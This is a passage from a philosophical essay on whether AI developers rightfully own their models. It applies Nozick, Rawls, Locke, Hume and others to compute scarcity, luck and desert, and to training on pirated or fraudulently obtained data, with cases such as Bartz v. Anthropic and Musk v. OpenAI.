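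It is hard to say how many people are in the translator's position. O'Neill and colleagues cite a review of research on AI and wellbeing in which about half the studies were positive. They were most positive about income, health and cognitive abilities, and most negative about inequality, social relationships and employment. These findings fit the example quite well, but the review counts researchers' views rather than lost jobs. O'Neill and colleagues also report that many economists expect new jobs to replace the old ones, while many AI researchers think that sufficiently general AI could cause mass unemployment.

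Nozick and Mack could say that people without land have no complaint because they can earn a better living by working for others. If AI did most jobs more cheaply than people, that answer would fail for anyone who owned nothing but their ability to work. O'Neill and colleagues would then want a wealth tax and a basic income, and Nozick's condition might also require some payment.

### When several developers pass separately

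Suppose 100 units of compute are for sale and a start-up needs 10. Six large developers want 25 each, four of them buy everything, and the start-up gets nothing. If any one of the four had stayed away, another large developer would have bought its share, and the start-up would still have had none. Judged alone, each buyer therefore passes the test of what would have happened without it. But if all six had stayed away and the factory had still made the chips, the start-up could have bought the 10 units it needed.

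Nozick forbade an owner to use his property to push others below the baseline "in coordination with others or independently of them". This clearly applies to a cartel, but it is less clear whether it applies to four buyers who never spoke to one another and each did nothing wrong. However, Nozick also limited what the owner of the last waterhole could charge, even though that owner had done nothing wrong.

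It seems reasonable to apply the test to the four together and then divide the burden among them. Each could offer 2.5 units at an ordinary price, which would give the start-up the 10 it needs. The same reasoning applies to the developers' bans on training competing models, since one developer's ban alone would do little harm.

Nozick believed that a free market wouldn't break his condition, and that people would hardly worry about it if states hadn't acted illegitimately in the past. He acknowledged that this was a factual claim. He expected rising prices to stop anyone from buying a whole supply. But rising prices shut out small buyers first, so they offer little protection to a start-up bidding against several very rich companies.

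### Does public knowledge create a right of access?

Some writers argue for access without asking whether anyone is worse off. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI shouldn't be only for those who can afford it, because AI systems learn mostly from knowledge that the public produced. It points out that patents and copyrights expire, which eventually returns knowledge to everyone, and that public libraries then make it available to people who can't pay.

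*The Right to AI* (2025) appeals to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, under which everyone should share in "scientific advancement and its benefits". It criticises companies that train models on public data and then restrict or charge for the results. It also argues that communities should be able to examine and influence the models, not just use them.

The argument from public knowledge doesn't by itself show that developers owe the public free access to AI. A historian may spend ten years reading in a public library and then sell the book she writes. Her use of a public library doesn't entitle her readers to free copies, and they can still read what she read. The public can likewise still read most of the text that developers used. The comparison with libraries doesn't show that developers must provide free access either, since taxpayers fund libraries, which usually buy their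 books. It supports public spending on AI access at least as well as it supports making companies provide it for free.

Gordon's argument about dependence fills part of the gap. Once people need AI to find work, deal with public offices or follow their children's schooling, those without it are worse off than before it existed. They would then have a claim to use a good enough model on affordable terms, even if the developer's own staff had written all the training data. A capped price, a free basic service, a public subsidy or an open-weight model on a public server could meet that claim without giving the public a stake in the company.

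A right to AI would cost more to honour than a right to read, because every answer uses chips and electricity. Crowcroft and colleagues expect shortages of energy and network capacity to make companies restrict access through higher prices, usage limits and terms that vary by region. They illustrate the demand with 1.47 billion phone users each sending 60 requests a second at peak times, or 88 billion requests a second. Sixty a second seems far too many for one phone. But if capacity does run short, a right of access will also need a rule about who goes first, and Crowcroft and colleagues want that rule to protect future generations as well as today's users.

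## Does it matter that the leader was lucky?

A company could buy its chips fairly, train its own weights and leave enough for everyone else, and still owe its lead mostly to luck. Critics may then say it doesn't deserve the lead and so has no right to keep it. The strength of this objection depends on the kind of luck and on whether people must deserve a thing to own it.

### What a leader can be lucky about

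Goold and Simon (2022), in *Lucky IP*, use Bill Gates's story to show how much a successful creator can owe to upbringing and timing. Gates's parents could afford a private school, which happened to buy a computer terminal and let him use it freely. He met Paul Allen there, when personal computers were only just becoming possible, and later said that without the school there would have been no Microsoft. The founders of AI companies have presumably had similar luck. Someone who finished a doctorate on neural networks in 2012, when graphics chips were making them practical, had much better timing than someone equally able who finished in 1992.

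A research bet involves another kind of luck. Suppose two laboratories each put $500 million into a different new training method. The methods look equally promising, but only one works. The winner was lucky, but it also took a risk that it could have declined.

A leader may also narrowly beat a rival doing the same work. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a model attempt the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Both scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July and Google DeepMind on 21 July. Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, said it had waited because the organisers wanted independent experts to check the results first. The two-day gap therefore shows very little about which company had done better work. It isn't even clear what should count as being first, as with Hume's messengers at the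 city gate.

### Nobody earned their talents

The best-known argument against giving people credit for luck comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) describes inborn talent as the result of a "natural lottery", and holds that nobody deserves their talents any more than they deserve to have rich parents. Even if a society opens every career to anyone with the ability, people's incomes will still depend on things that are "arbitrary from a moral point of view". He thinks this is true of hard work too, because even the willingness to make an effort depends partly on a happy family and good circumstances.

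Rawls would let people keep some of what they gain by luck. His difference principle allows some people better prospects than others if the arrangement improves the prospects of the worst off. On this view, a founder could become very rich if the hope of such wealth leads people to build things that help the poorest, and if smaller fortunes would help the poorest less.

Luck egalitarians hold that it is unjust for people to be worse off through no choice or fault of their own. They rely on Ronald Dworkin's distinction between option luck, the result of a gamble that someone could have declined, and brute luck, which is all other luck (Brouwer and Kloeg, *Luck egalitarianism*, 2025). Most would compensate someone who loses a house to a meteorite, but not someone who loses money on shares. On this view, a laboratory that gambled on a training method that failed couldn't demand a share of the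 winner's gains.

This justifies the winner's advantage over the other laboratory, but not obviously over everyone else. An engineer who had the same idea but no backer never had a chance to make the bet, and a translator who lost work to the resulting model didn't gamble on anything. Luck egalitarians also need what they call a principle of stakes, which settles how much of a gamble's outcome the gambler should bear. If gamblers bear the whole outcome, a laboratory that guessed right about a training method keeps whatever the guess turns out to be worth. Other principles would leave gamblers with only the results they deserve, or with the share that is best for society.

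These theories are about how people's lives go, so applying them to a company means looking at its founders, staff and shareholders. Some shareholders may be pension savers with less money than the average citizen. Taxes and public services probably deal with people's bad luck better than taking chips from a particular firm would.

The objection can also count against everyone, not just the leader. *Justice and Bad Luck*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses the principle that if the causes of something are a matter of luck, so is the thing itself. Every choice can be traced back to causes that existed before the chooser did, so on this principle nobody deserves anything, including the rival who came second.

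### Owning without deserving

Nozick replied to Rawls that the foundations of desert needn't be "themselves deserved, all the way down". A painter can earn the right to keep her painting without having earned her talent. He then restated the argument so that it didn't depend on desert at all:

1. People are entitled to their natural talents, whether or not they deserve them.
2. An entitlement to something carries over to whatever comes out of it by a legitimate process.
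3. People's holdings flow from their talents.
4. So people are entitled to their holdings.

Nozick added that each of us exists because one sperm cell rather than another fertilised an egg, and that the successful cell was no more deserving than the others. If nothing morally important could come from an arbitrary fact, no particular person's existence could be morally important.

Rawls agreed that being entitled to something is different from deserving it. He noted that people often say after a game that the losing side deserved to win, without denying that the winners are entitled to the championship. He thought entitlement comes from rules that must themselves be just, so a society that finds its prizes too large may offer smaller ones. Nozick thought it depends instead on how a person got the thing, and that wanting a different overall result is no reason to take it away.

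Pointing out that a company was lucky isn't enough to show that it doesn't own its models. But the second step of Nozick's argument covers only legitimate processes. He also noted that anyone who thinks some people have a right to the fruits of others' labour will reject the first premise of a closely related argument. His reply therefore doesn't help a developer against writers who say the developer used their work without permission.

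### Finders, keepers

The economist Israel Kirzner denied that an alert discoverer is merely lucky. His *Discovery, Capitalism and Distributive Justice* treats discovery as a third source of income, distinct from productive work and chance. Suppose a trader notices that a kind of pot sells for $5 in one town and $12 in the next. Anyone could have noticed this, but the opportunity was useless until someone did. According to a review published by FEE, a free-market organisation, Kirzner thinks the trader has in effect created the opportunity, and many people think that whoever creates a thing is entitled to it. Kirzner's "finders-keepers rule", which Econlib quotes, gives an unowned object to the first person who discovers that it is available and valuable and takes possession of it.

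The argument suits a founder who realised before others that larger language models would be worth building. It suits a training run less well, because Kirzner distinguished discovery from search and thought that discovery uses up no resources. A laboratory that spends a billion dollars looking for better methods is searching, so it has to base its claim on the work and money it put in. The argument is also meant to justify profit, so the trader may keep her $7 a pot but doesn't get control of the pottery trade.

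Kirzner's argument is weakest when several people are about to make the same discovery. If a second trader would have noticed the prices on Thursday, the trader who noticed them on Tuesday created the opportunity only two days early. She can fairly keep what she earned in those two days, but it is hard to see why she should be able to keep the second trader out for years afterwards.

### Mould, monkeys and a training run

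In 1928 Alexander Fleming came back from holiday to find that mould had got into one of his cultures and was stopping the bacteria from growing. The discovery led to penicillin, but Fleming didn't seek a patent. He said that nature had invented penicillin and he had only found it by accident. Mark Lemley, whose doubts about copyright in weights came up earlier, has argued that intellectual property law can't be about rewarding labour, since it gives valuable rights to accidental discoverers and to photographers who happen to be in the right place. Goold and Simon defend the labour theory against this objection but set aside the theory's other problems.

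Goold and Simon argue that most lucky creators also worked. Abraham Zapruder didn't know he was about to film the assassination of President Kennedy. But he had given up a plan to film downtown, rejected the view from his office window, and climbed onto a four-foot concrete block despite his vertigo. The photographer David Slater wanted close-ups of macaques in Indonesia, but they were nervous around people. By his account, he set up the lighting and focus, left the camera near them with a remote trigger, and waited until a grinning monkey took its own picture. Lawyers disagree about whether Slater owns the copyright, but Goold and Simon think he has a good claim. They call such works "normally" lucky, because labour and luck produced them together.

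Their example of a "purely" lucky creation comes from the film *Forrest Gump*. The hero wipes his muddy face on a yellow shirt and leaves a smiley face on it, but he has no labour claim to the image. They also put Fleming's mould in this category, but not the penicillin, because isolating it from the mould was extremely difficult.

It isn't easy to say how much work is enough. Goold and Simon point out that Locke required very little, since picking up acorns was enough. They conclude that Darnella Frazier, who was 17 when she filmed the murder of George Floyd on her phone, did enough to own the video. But wiping one's face takes about as much effort as picking up acorns, so the amount of work can't distinguish Frazier from Gump. Goold and Simon suggest in a footnote that an act counts as relevant labour when someone does it with creative intentions. Frazier meant to record what was happening,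 while Gump only meant to clean his face.

Goold and Simon want fairly modest changes in the law. They think courts should accept that luck plays a part in nearly all creative work and ask whether a work is substantially the product of someone's creativity, even if that person didn't control exactly how it turned out. If too many purely lucky creations get protection, lawmakers could demand more originality for copyright or redraw the line between an invention and a mere discovery. Goold and Simon would tolerate a few mistakes, since no legal system can catch every undeserved claim. They also think a creator can deserve a right without deserving all the money it brings in, so the law could make some rights shorter or narrower.

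AI researchers have had accidents much like Fleming's. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2024 that Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, two researchers at OpenAI, had been trying to teach language models to add. The models memorised the sums they saw but failed on new ones. Then the researchers accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours, and found that a model had learned to add. On Goold and Simon's test this was normal luck, because the researchers had built the model and were trying to teach it arithmetic.

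A harder case would be a company that trains a model to write ordinary prose and finds that it can also design useful proteins. Nobody at the company intended that, but they made the weights on purpose, just as Slater set out to get photographs without knowing which ones he would get. If labour gives a developer any claim to its weights, an unexpected ability doesn't remove that claim.

Discovering that this kind of training produces this ability is more like Fleming finding the mould. It gives the company little justification for stopping another laboratory from training a model in the same way. If the company's scientists then spent a year making the protein designs reliable, they would have a better claim to the method they developed, as Fleming's successors did to the penicillin they isolated.

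### How much should a narrow winner get?

Even if a leader doesn't deserve its position, it doesn't follow that somebody else does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Susan Hurley about two people who live alone on separate islands, one fertile and one barren. The inequality between them is due to luck, but this doesn't tell us what each would have had without luck, or whether they would have had equal amounts. Similarly, if one laboratory beats another by two days, handing its lead to the loser would only replace one lucky winner with another. Handing the lead to the public might be a good idea, but it would need a different argument.

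Luck is more relevant to the size of the reward. Suppose a discovery is worth $100 million a year, and laboratory A makes it three weeks before laboratory B, which was doing the same work. If A gets a 20-year patent, it can earn up to $2 billion, while B isn't allowed to use even what it discovered independently. If A's reward matches its head start, it gets the whole market for three weeks, worth about $6 million, and then has to compete with B.

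Nozick's limits on patents support the smaller reward, since they would leave B free to use its own discovery. Copyright already works a little like this. In 1945 Alfred Eisenstaedt took a famous picture of a sailor kissing a nurse in Times Square, and a naval photographer, Victor Jorgensen, photographed the same kiss from another angle. Eisenstaedt owned his picture but had no right to stop people from using Jorgensen's.

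Even if both laboratories had a fair chance to win the larger prize, that alone wouldn't justify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a caste society that assigns babies to castes by a fair lottery. Everyone starts with the same prospects, yet the society still seems unjust.

A better defence is that small rewards may discourage research. If the discovery cost each laboratory $50 million, three weeks of sales would cover little of it. But if B had been working on something else and would have needed three years to catch up, A would have earned $300 million. Matching the reward to the head start pays laboratories well for work that nobody else was about to do and poorly for duplicating a rival's work, which should also make wasteful races less attractive. Laboratories can't always tell what their rivals are doing, though, so some would still lose money.

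A short lead is also hard to keep short. In three weeks A might sign up the largest customers and use the publicity to raise money for next year's chips. B might then never catch up, even though it made the same discovery by itself. By then A will have done much more work, and nobody could say exactly how much of its success came from its three-week lead. It would be easier to let A keep what it has earned but forbid it to make exclusive deals that stop B from buying chips.

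## What follows if something was taken by fraud or force?

Under nearly every theory of property, someone who gets a thing by deceiving or threatening its owner gains no right to it. A laboratory that beats another by three weeks is different, because it was lucky but took nothing from its rival. Fraud and force are harder to deal with once the taker has sold the thing or made something valuable with it, and other people have come to depend on the result.

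### Can force create a right?

In *The Social Contract*, Rousseau argued that it makes no sense to say force creates a right. If it did, anyone who overpowered the strongest man would take over his right as well, so the right would last only as long as the strength. Calling it a right would add nothing to saying that he is strong. In his example, a robber with a pistol can make a traveller hand over his purse, but if the traveller could keep it hidden, he would have no duty to give it up.

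Fraud is a less obvious case than force, because the victim agrees to an exchange. But the exchange he agrees to is not the one that takes place. If a dealer knows that a painting is by Vermeer but tells its owner it is a cheap copy, an owner who accepts $50 has agreed to sell a copy, not a Vermeer.

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer turned this reasoning against landowners in *Social Statics* (1851). In the ninth chapter, he traced existing land titles to violence and fraud. He argued that no number of later sales could make them valid, because "though nothing be multiplied for ever, it will not produce one." He also rejected the view that time cures a bad title, asking at what rate per annum an invalid claim becomes valid.

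Spencer concluded that society should own the land and rent it out. This doesn't follow from the bad titles alone. If a Norman knight stole a farm in 1066, the best claim might belong to the heirs of the Saxon who lost it, not to society. Spencer needed a separate argument, that everyone has an equal right to use the earth. Critics of AI companies need a similar argument to get from "the company's title is bad" to "the public owns the model". Spencer also admitted that many landowners had paid for their estates with honestly earned money, which complicated taking the land back, and he later gave up the proposal.

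Nozick's principle of rectification covers holdings taken by fraud or force, but he only sketched how it would work. He suggested estimating what would probably have happened without the injustice and moving people's holdings towards that. Where nobody can trace the victims, he considered a rough substitute of organising society so that its worst-off group does as well as possible. He reasoned that the victims' descendants are more likely to be in that group, though he allowed that this particular rule might be implausible.

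### Would any title survive such scrutiny?

Hume made the same factual claim as Spencer a century earlier, but drew the opposite conclusion. In his essay *Of the Original Contract* (1748), he wrote that all property in lasting things like land and houses "must, in some period, have been founded on fraud and injustice". He thought human society couldn't bear a close inquiry into those origins. If any owner could lose his house because of a crime in the twelfth century, property rules would no longer secure anyone's possessions.

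Hume's reply is strong for old farms, where the records are gone and generations of innocent people have built their lives around the result. It is much weaker for AI, where the events are a few years old, most of the people who took part still work in the industry, and in some cases a court has their emails. Returning a bicycle stolen last week doesn't threaten anyone's security of possession, and neither, for the most part, does paying for a book that a company pirated in 2021.

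Waldron made a different argument in *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992). He imagined two groups on a dry plain, each with its own waterhole and plenty of water for everyone. Members of one group start to drink at the other's waterhole without permission, which is unjust. Then a drought dries up every waterhole except that one. The owners would now have to share it even with strangers, so it is no longer unjust for the intruders to continue drinking there. The owners' right to keep others out depended on there being enough water elsewhere. Waldron thought something similar may have happened to land that settlers took from indigenous peoples, as populations grew and more people needed it.

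The argument doesn't excuse the intruders' earlier drinking, for which they may still owe something, and it gives them only a share of the water, not ownership of the waterhole. Both limits matter for AI. Suppose a company trains a medical model on patient records it got by lying to hospitals, and five years later thousands of clinics rely on it. The patients' needs are a good reason not to switch the model off, but they don't justify leaving it with the company, because another organisation could run it. The company also caused the dependence, whereas Waldron's intruders didn't cause the drought. If wrongdoers could gain a right to what they took by making others depend on it, they would have a strong reason to create that dependence quickly.

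### Does a stolen ingredient spoil the product?

A developer that defrauds people of their data doesn't simply keep the data. It makes a model with them, together with chips and engineers it has paid for. Li (2019), in *Data Ownership, Fraud and the Tainted AI*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, argues that the fraud carries over to the model. A claim to a product is tainted, in this sense, if a wrongly obtained input weakens it. Li's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

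1. Person A owns something, such as data.
2. Person B acts unjustly in getting A to surrender it.
3. Because B acted unjustly, B's ownership of whatever B makes with it is tainted.
4. So somebody should take steps to rectify the taint.

To support the first premise, Li argues that people own information they produce by mental effort alone, such as a Go player's moves or a user's judgement of an AI system's answer. A person's height is different because no labour produced it, but Li thinks people own their labour in reporting it. Li admits that, on this view, a sensor in a public place could measure passers-by without violating anyone's property rights.

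To defend the second premise, Li defines fraud as an exchange in which one side accepts an offer containing information meant to mislead them about its character or value. In Li's main example, scientists want to reach a valuable material at the top of a mountain. They discover that if enough people walk on one patch of ground near a village, a landslide will open a path, so they build a circus beside that patch. The villagers come for the show and don't realise that by walking there they are doing the scientists' work. Li compares this to Google's security puzzles, in which people who thought they were proving they weren't robots also helped to train a text-recognition system.

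The circus is a less clear case of fraud than Li thinks. The scientists keep their purpose quiet, but buyers and sellers often do that, and the villagers get the show they came for. The puzzles are somewhat closer to fraud, since the explanation users received left out half of what was happening. A company that promised not to train on private messages and then did would clearly meet Li's definition. Li is more convincing in rejecting the reply that free services are fair payment. Drawing on Nozick, Li argues that someone who tricks people into a joint project can't then set the price of their help and claim those people have received their share.

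The third premise is the weakest. Li starts from the workmanship ideal, on which a person who combines her abilities with justly acquired resources owns the result. Li adds a "negative thesis" that if she acquired the resources unjustly, she doesn't own the result. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. If a museum admits everyone who buys a ticket, it doesn't follow that it admits nobody else, since children might get in free.

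Li argues that the negative thesis needs no complete theory of justice, because practically everyone agrees that theft and fraud are wrong. But people who agree on that can still disagree about who owns something made with stolen goods. If a carpenter steals a hammer and uses it to make a table from his own wood, he must return the hammer and probably pay for its use, but few people would say that he doesn't own the table.

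The second premise also doesn't cover the best-known cases, because it applies only when the victim gives up ownership. A novelist whose book a company downloads from a pirate site still owns the copyright. Rewording the premise to cover any violation of the owner's rights would be easy, but the argument would still need to explain when a wrongly obtained input undermines the maker's right to control the product. That presumably depends partly on how much the input contributed and whether the maker knew it was stolen.

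### The table made from stolen wood

Courts have dealt with the same problem for centuries. Suppose a man takes wood worth $100 from his neighbour's land and makes a table worth $1,000. He has added $900 of value, but he could not have made the table without the wood.

Justinian's lawyers decided who owned a product by asking whether it could be turned back into its material. A silver cup belonged to the owner of the silver, because it could be melted down, but wine belonged to the person who made it, even from someone else's grapes. American judges have paid more attention to the maker's honesty. In *Wetherbee v. Green* (1871), a man who believed he had permission cut trees worth about $25 and made them into barrel hoops worth nearly $700. Michigan's supreme court held that someone who did this in good faith could keep the hoops and pay for the trees. In *Silsbury v. McCoon* (1850), New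 York's highest court held that if a man knowingly takes another's corn and distils it, the whiskey belongs to the owner of the corn.

Under the American rules, then, the table-maker pays $100 if he took the wood by honest mistake, but loses the whole table, including $900 of his own work, if he stole the wood. The neighbour gets a windfall, but for a good reason. If a thief only had to pay the price of the wood, he could use theft to buy from people who don't want to sell.

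The rule for thieves is harder to apply when the stolen part is small. Under another Roman rule, someone whose beam had been built into another man's house could claim twice the beam's value, but couldn't have the house pulled down to get it back. A language model is more like the house than the table. Its training data comes from millions of owners, and if each of them could claim the whole model, no claim would be worth anything.

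The comparison with wood also has a limit that favours the developer. The neighbour has lost a tree and can point to the table made from it. A novelist whose book a company copied without permission has a serious complaint, but does not obviously have a claim to whatever the company made afterwards.

### Pirated books and the models trained on them

In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic over books it had copied. The US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). In early 2021 an Anthropic co-founder downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. The company later took at least five million copies from the pirate library LibGen and at least two million from another, the Pirate Library Mirror. It could have bought books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he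 called a "legal/practice/business slog". In 2024, after becoming less keen on training on pirated books, the company spent many millions of dollars on printed ones, cut off their bindings and scanned them, but it also kept the pirated copies.

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled separately on whether each type of copying by Anthropic was fair use. Using books to train models was fair use, which he called "exceedingly transformative". Scanning the printed books was also fair use, because Anthropic had paid for them and merely replaced paper with files. But keeping pirated books in a permanent, general-purpose library was not fair use. One of his reasons, quoted by the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025), was that Anthropic hadn't needed or used every copy for training.

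The ruling goes against Li's third premise, or at least a simple version of it. The judge found that Anthropic had obtained the books wrongly, but he didn't conclude that it had trained its models wrongly, even though he assumed they had memorised the books. The writers didn't allege, however, that Claude had ever given users infringing copies. The judge may have been less tolerant of piracy than this suggests. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025), he also had doubts about the initial downloading from pirate sites. A ruling about copyright doesn't settle who has the better moral claim to the model.

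Anthropic agreed to settle in August 2025, before a trial on damages. The same court gave final approval on 20 July 2026, in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about $3,000 a work before costs and fees. That is four times the usual statutory minimum of $750, though a court can award up to $150,000 a work. By April, rightsholders had claimed 91.3% of the works, and the owners of only 1,802 works had validly opted out. Several people have since appealed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

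The settlement covers only books from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror whose American copyright was registered in time. An author who never registered her book gets nothing, even if Anthropic downloaded it. Those in the settlement gave up claims about how Anthropic acquired and copied their books, but kept claims about what its models produce and about anything it did from 25 August 2025 onwards.

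Anthropic had to destroy the files from the two pirate libraries, subject to any duty to preserve evidence, but it didn't have to delete or retrain any models. This treats the pirated books like the beam in the house.

Nozick's test implies, oddly, that the piracy may have cost most authors little. Without it, Anthropic would probably have bought the books sooner, but many of those it did buy were second-hand, and authors earn nothing from used copies. Authors lost more if Anthropic would otherwise have paid for licences, and the judge noted that it might have reached agreements with publishers if it had kept up its talks with them in 2024. Either way, $3,000 is probably far more than a typical author lost. But the thief loses the table because charging him only what he would have paid anyway would give him no reason to ask first, and the same is true of a pirate.

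### When the company itself began as a charity

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI raised the same kind of complaint about a whole company. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and Musk, one of its founders, gave it $38 million in its early years. It later built a commercial business valued at $852 billion by the time of the trial, according to the Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk accused OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, of betraying the charitable purpose of his gifts and enriching themselves. He wanted Altman removed from the board and up to $134 billion in what he called ill-gotten gains paid to OpenAI's charitable arm.

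Musk's lawyer compared the change to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos, the Daily Journal reports. OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, that the gifts came without conditions, and that Musk himself had proposed a for-profit structure under his control. It also said it needed the new structure to pay for competing with Google DeepMind.

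On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of evidence and less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors decided unanimously that Musk had sued too late. OpenAI relied on time limits of three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, as The Free Press Journal explains. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), the jurors answered only the questions about timing, so they did not decide whether anyone had broken a trust. They also did not rule on OpenAI's argument that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire its staff for a rival business, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced the next day that he would appeal.

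Time limits on lawsuits give a practical answer to Spencer's question of how long it takes a wrong to become a right. They exist for roughly Hume's reasons, since memories fade and other people invest on the assumption that a matter is closed. But a deadline only stops a claimant from suing, so the verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI's leaders wronged the charity.

Even if Musk had won, the case wouldn't have shown that OpenAI's assets belonged to him. A donor gives up his money, so when a charity is looted, the losers are the charity and the people it was meant to serve. It therefore matters whether the nonprofit got a fair price. The nonprofit still owns about a quarter of the business, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, allowed the 2025 restructuring after OpenAI accepted conditions. It is also hard to say how much of the company grew from Musk's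 gifts. They equal about 1/22,000 of its valuation, but early money can matter far more than that, because without it there might have been no company for others to invest in.

### What should a wrongdoer give up?

Anyone who accepts that a developer wrongly obtained an input still has to decide what it should hand over, and to whom.

| Remedy | What the developer gives up | Who gains | Example |
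|---|---|---|---|
| Return | The thing itself | Its owner | Stolen chips |
| Payment | Money | Victims whom someone can identify | *Bartz v. Anthropic* |
| Deletion | The model | Usually nobody directly | US Federal Trade Commission orders |
| Surrender of gains | Whatever it gained by the wrong | Victims or the public | Musk's unsuccessful claim |
| Equity | Part of the company | Victims or the public | The Clearview settlement |

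Returning stolen chips helps their owner, who has lost them and can use them again, but returning a copy does little for an author whose book Anthropic copied, since she never lost her own file.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, has ordered companies to delete models. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, misled many users about whether it applied face recognition to their pictures. It also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. In 2021 the FTC made it delete the face-recognition models it had built with users' photos. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, wrote that the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". In 2022 the FTC reached a similar settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, whose app had collected children's data without their parents' consent. WW had to delete any algorithms it had developed with the data,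 and paid $1.5 million.

These orders are nearly as strict as the rule for the thief's table, because the companies lost their own work too. That seems right for face recognition, where each further use of the model might continue the original wrong. It is harder to justify deleting a language model because a small part of its training text was pirated. Deletion would destroy the work of thousands of people and inconvenience millions of users, and the writers would get nothing except perhaps some satisfaction. It would also be useless once anyone had published the weights.

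Surrender of gains leaves the model intact but takes away the profit from cheating. In *Disgorging the Fruits of Historical Wrongdoing* (2013), Robert Goodin argued that people should give up what they gained from a wrong even if they did nothing wrong themselves. Under this remedy, nobody has to trace every victim or calculate each one's loss, which would be hopeless when the victims wrote millions of web pages.

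Someone has to calculate the gain. If a developer earns $500 million from a model and would have earned $480 million without the pirated books, it gained $20 million and owes that amount. In practice, nobody can retrain the model many times to find out what it would have earned without the books. And if regulators catch only half of those who cheat, taking back exactly $20 million still leaves cheaters $10 million ahead on average, so a remedy meant to deter has to take more than the gain.

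In *Sharing the Algorithm*, law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose that generative AI companies pay a one-time tax in shares. The public would then own part of each company and have a say in how managers run it. They point out that the tax would reach companies with no profits to tax. They prefer it to banning or destroying AI because that would also destroy AI's benefits. They expect owners to challenge the tax in court as an unconstitutional taking of property, and admit that it could invite corruption.

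The tax is a poor remedy for fraud, though. A developer that paid for every word would owe shares just like one that pirated them, and a novelist whose books were pirated would get no more than a neighbour who never wrote anything. Bearer-Friend and Polcz give other reasons for the tax, including lost jobs and concentrated wealth, which seem to support it better.

Equity can also go to the victims themselves. People whose faces Clearview AI had put in its face-recognition system sued the company, and in 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gave them a 23% stake. A stake can compensate victims when a company has little cash. But people who objected to face recognition now benefit if Clearview sells more of it.

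Li's proposal is more radical. The state would be the sole owner of AI technology and training data, and would lease both to worker cooperatives. Li rejects a market in which developers openly buy people's data, because the sellers would still have no share in the finished model. This argument has little to do with fraud. A farmer who knowingly sells wheat to a baker has no claim on the bread, and if the price is unfair because the baker is the only buyer, the farmer needs better bargaining power more than a share of the bakery.

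### Stealing from someone with a flawed title

A hacker who copies a developer's weights can't justify it by saying that the developer trained the model on pirated books. If the developer did, the books' authors have a complaint against it, but they haven't authorized the hacker to act on that complaint.

In the Minnesota case *Anderson v. Gouldberg* (1892), the defendants had taken pine logs from a man who had apparently got them by trespassing on someone else's land. The state's supreme court held that he could still recover them, because his possession was good against everyone except the true owner and people acting for the owner. The court feared that otherwise, once a thing had left its rightful owner's hands, there would be an endless series of seizures and reprisals. Rousseau's argument leads to the same conclusion, because if force gave the first taker no right, it can't give the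 second taker one either.

The position of later recipients varies more, as the case of the dealer who unknowingly bought the stolen stool shows. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI had obtained its trade secrets by hiring xAI's engineers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* that the judge read xAI's complaint as describing at most the passive receipt of information, which isn't misappropriation under the federal statute. xAI is appealing. The case wasn't about weights, but it suggests that a company that receives a rival's secrets without seeking them is in a better position than one that asks an employee to bring them, though neither becomes the owner.

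Weights are also much harder to recover than logs. In 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within days someone posted the weights on a public forum. Meta sent takedown notices, but people had already made copies. Someone who downloaded a copy wronged Meta less than the leaker did, but had no more right than the leaker to sell it as his own.

A state that seizes model weights differs from a thief only if it has a better reason than its strength. It might be enforcing a court's judgment for authors whose work the developer took, or preventing a danger. The flaw in the developer's title isn't a reason for the state to keep the model, just as a police officer who takes a stolen bicycle from a thief doesn't become its owner. In the United States, the government can also take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation. If a court valued the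 weights at $10 billion and found that the developer owed the authors $1 billion for what it had taken, the government would still have to pay the full $10 billion, and the authors could reasonably ask for their $1 billion out of that payment.

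## Does owning powerful AI give a right to rule with it?

A developer that rightfully owns its model may run it, rent it out or lock it away. But if the model is far more capable than anyone else's, those choices might determine which companies survive or which country wins a war. The developer would need a further argument to show it has a right to decide such things.

### The man who owned the world

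Locke considered the most extreme case of ownership, a man who owns the entire earth. In the first of his *Two Treatises of Government*, he attacked Sir Robert Filmer, a defender of absolute monarchy. Filmer had argued that God gave Adam the world as his private property, and that Adam was therefore king over all his descendants. Locke denied that God had made any such gift, but he also asked what would follow if God had.

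Locke thought the best argument for Filmer was that the owner of the world could starve anyone who refused to obey him. He answered that if ownership carried this power, that would be a good reason to think nobody had ever owned so much. He also held that a person with no other way to survive has a right to what he needs from someone else's surplus. An owner who withholds food to make a hungry man his vassal is therefore no better than a strong man who holds a dagger to a weaker man's throat and offers him death or slavery.

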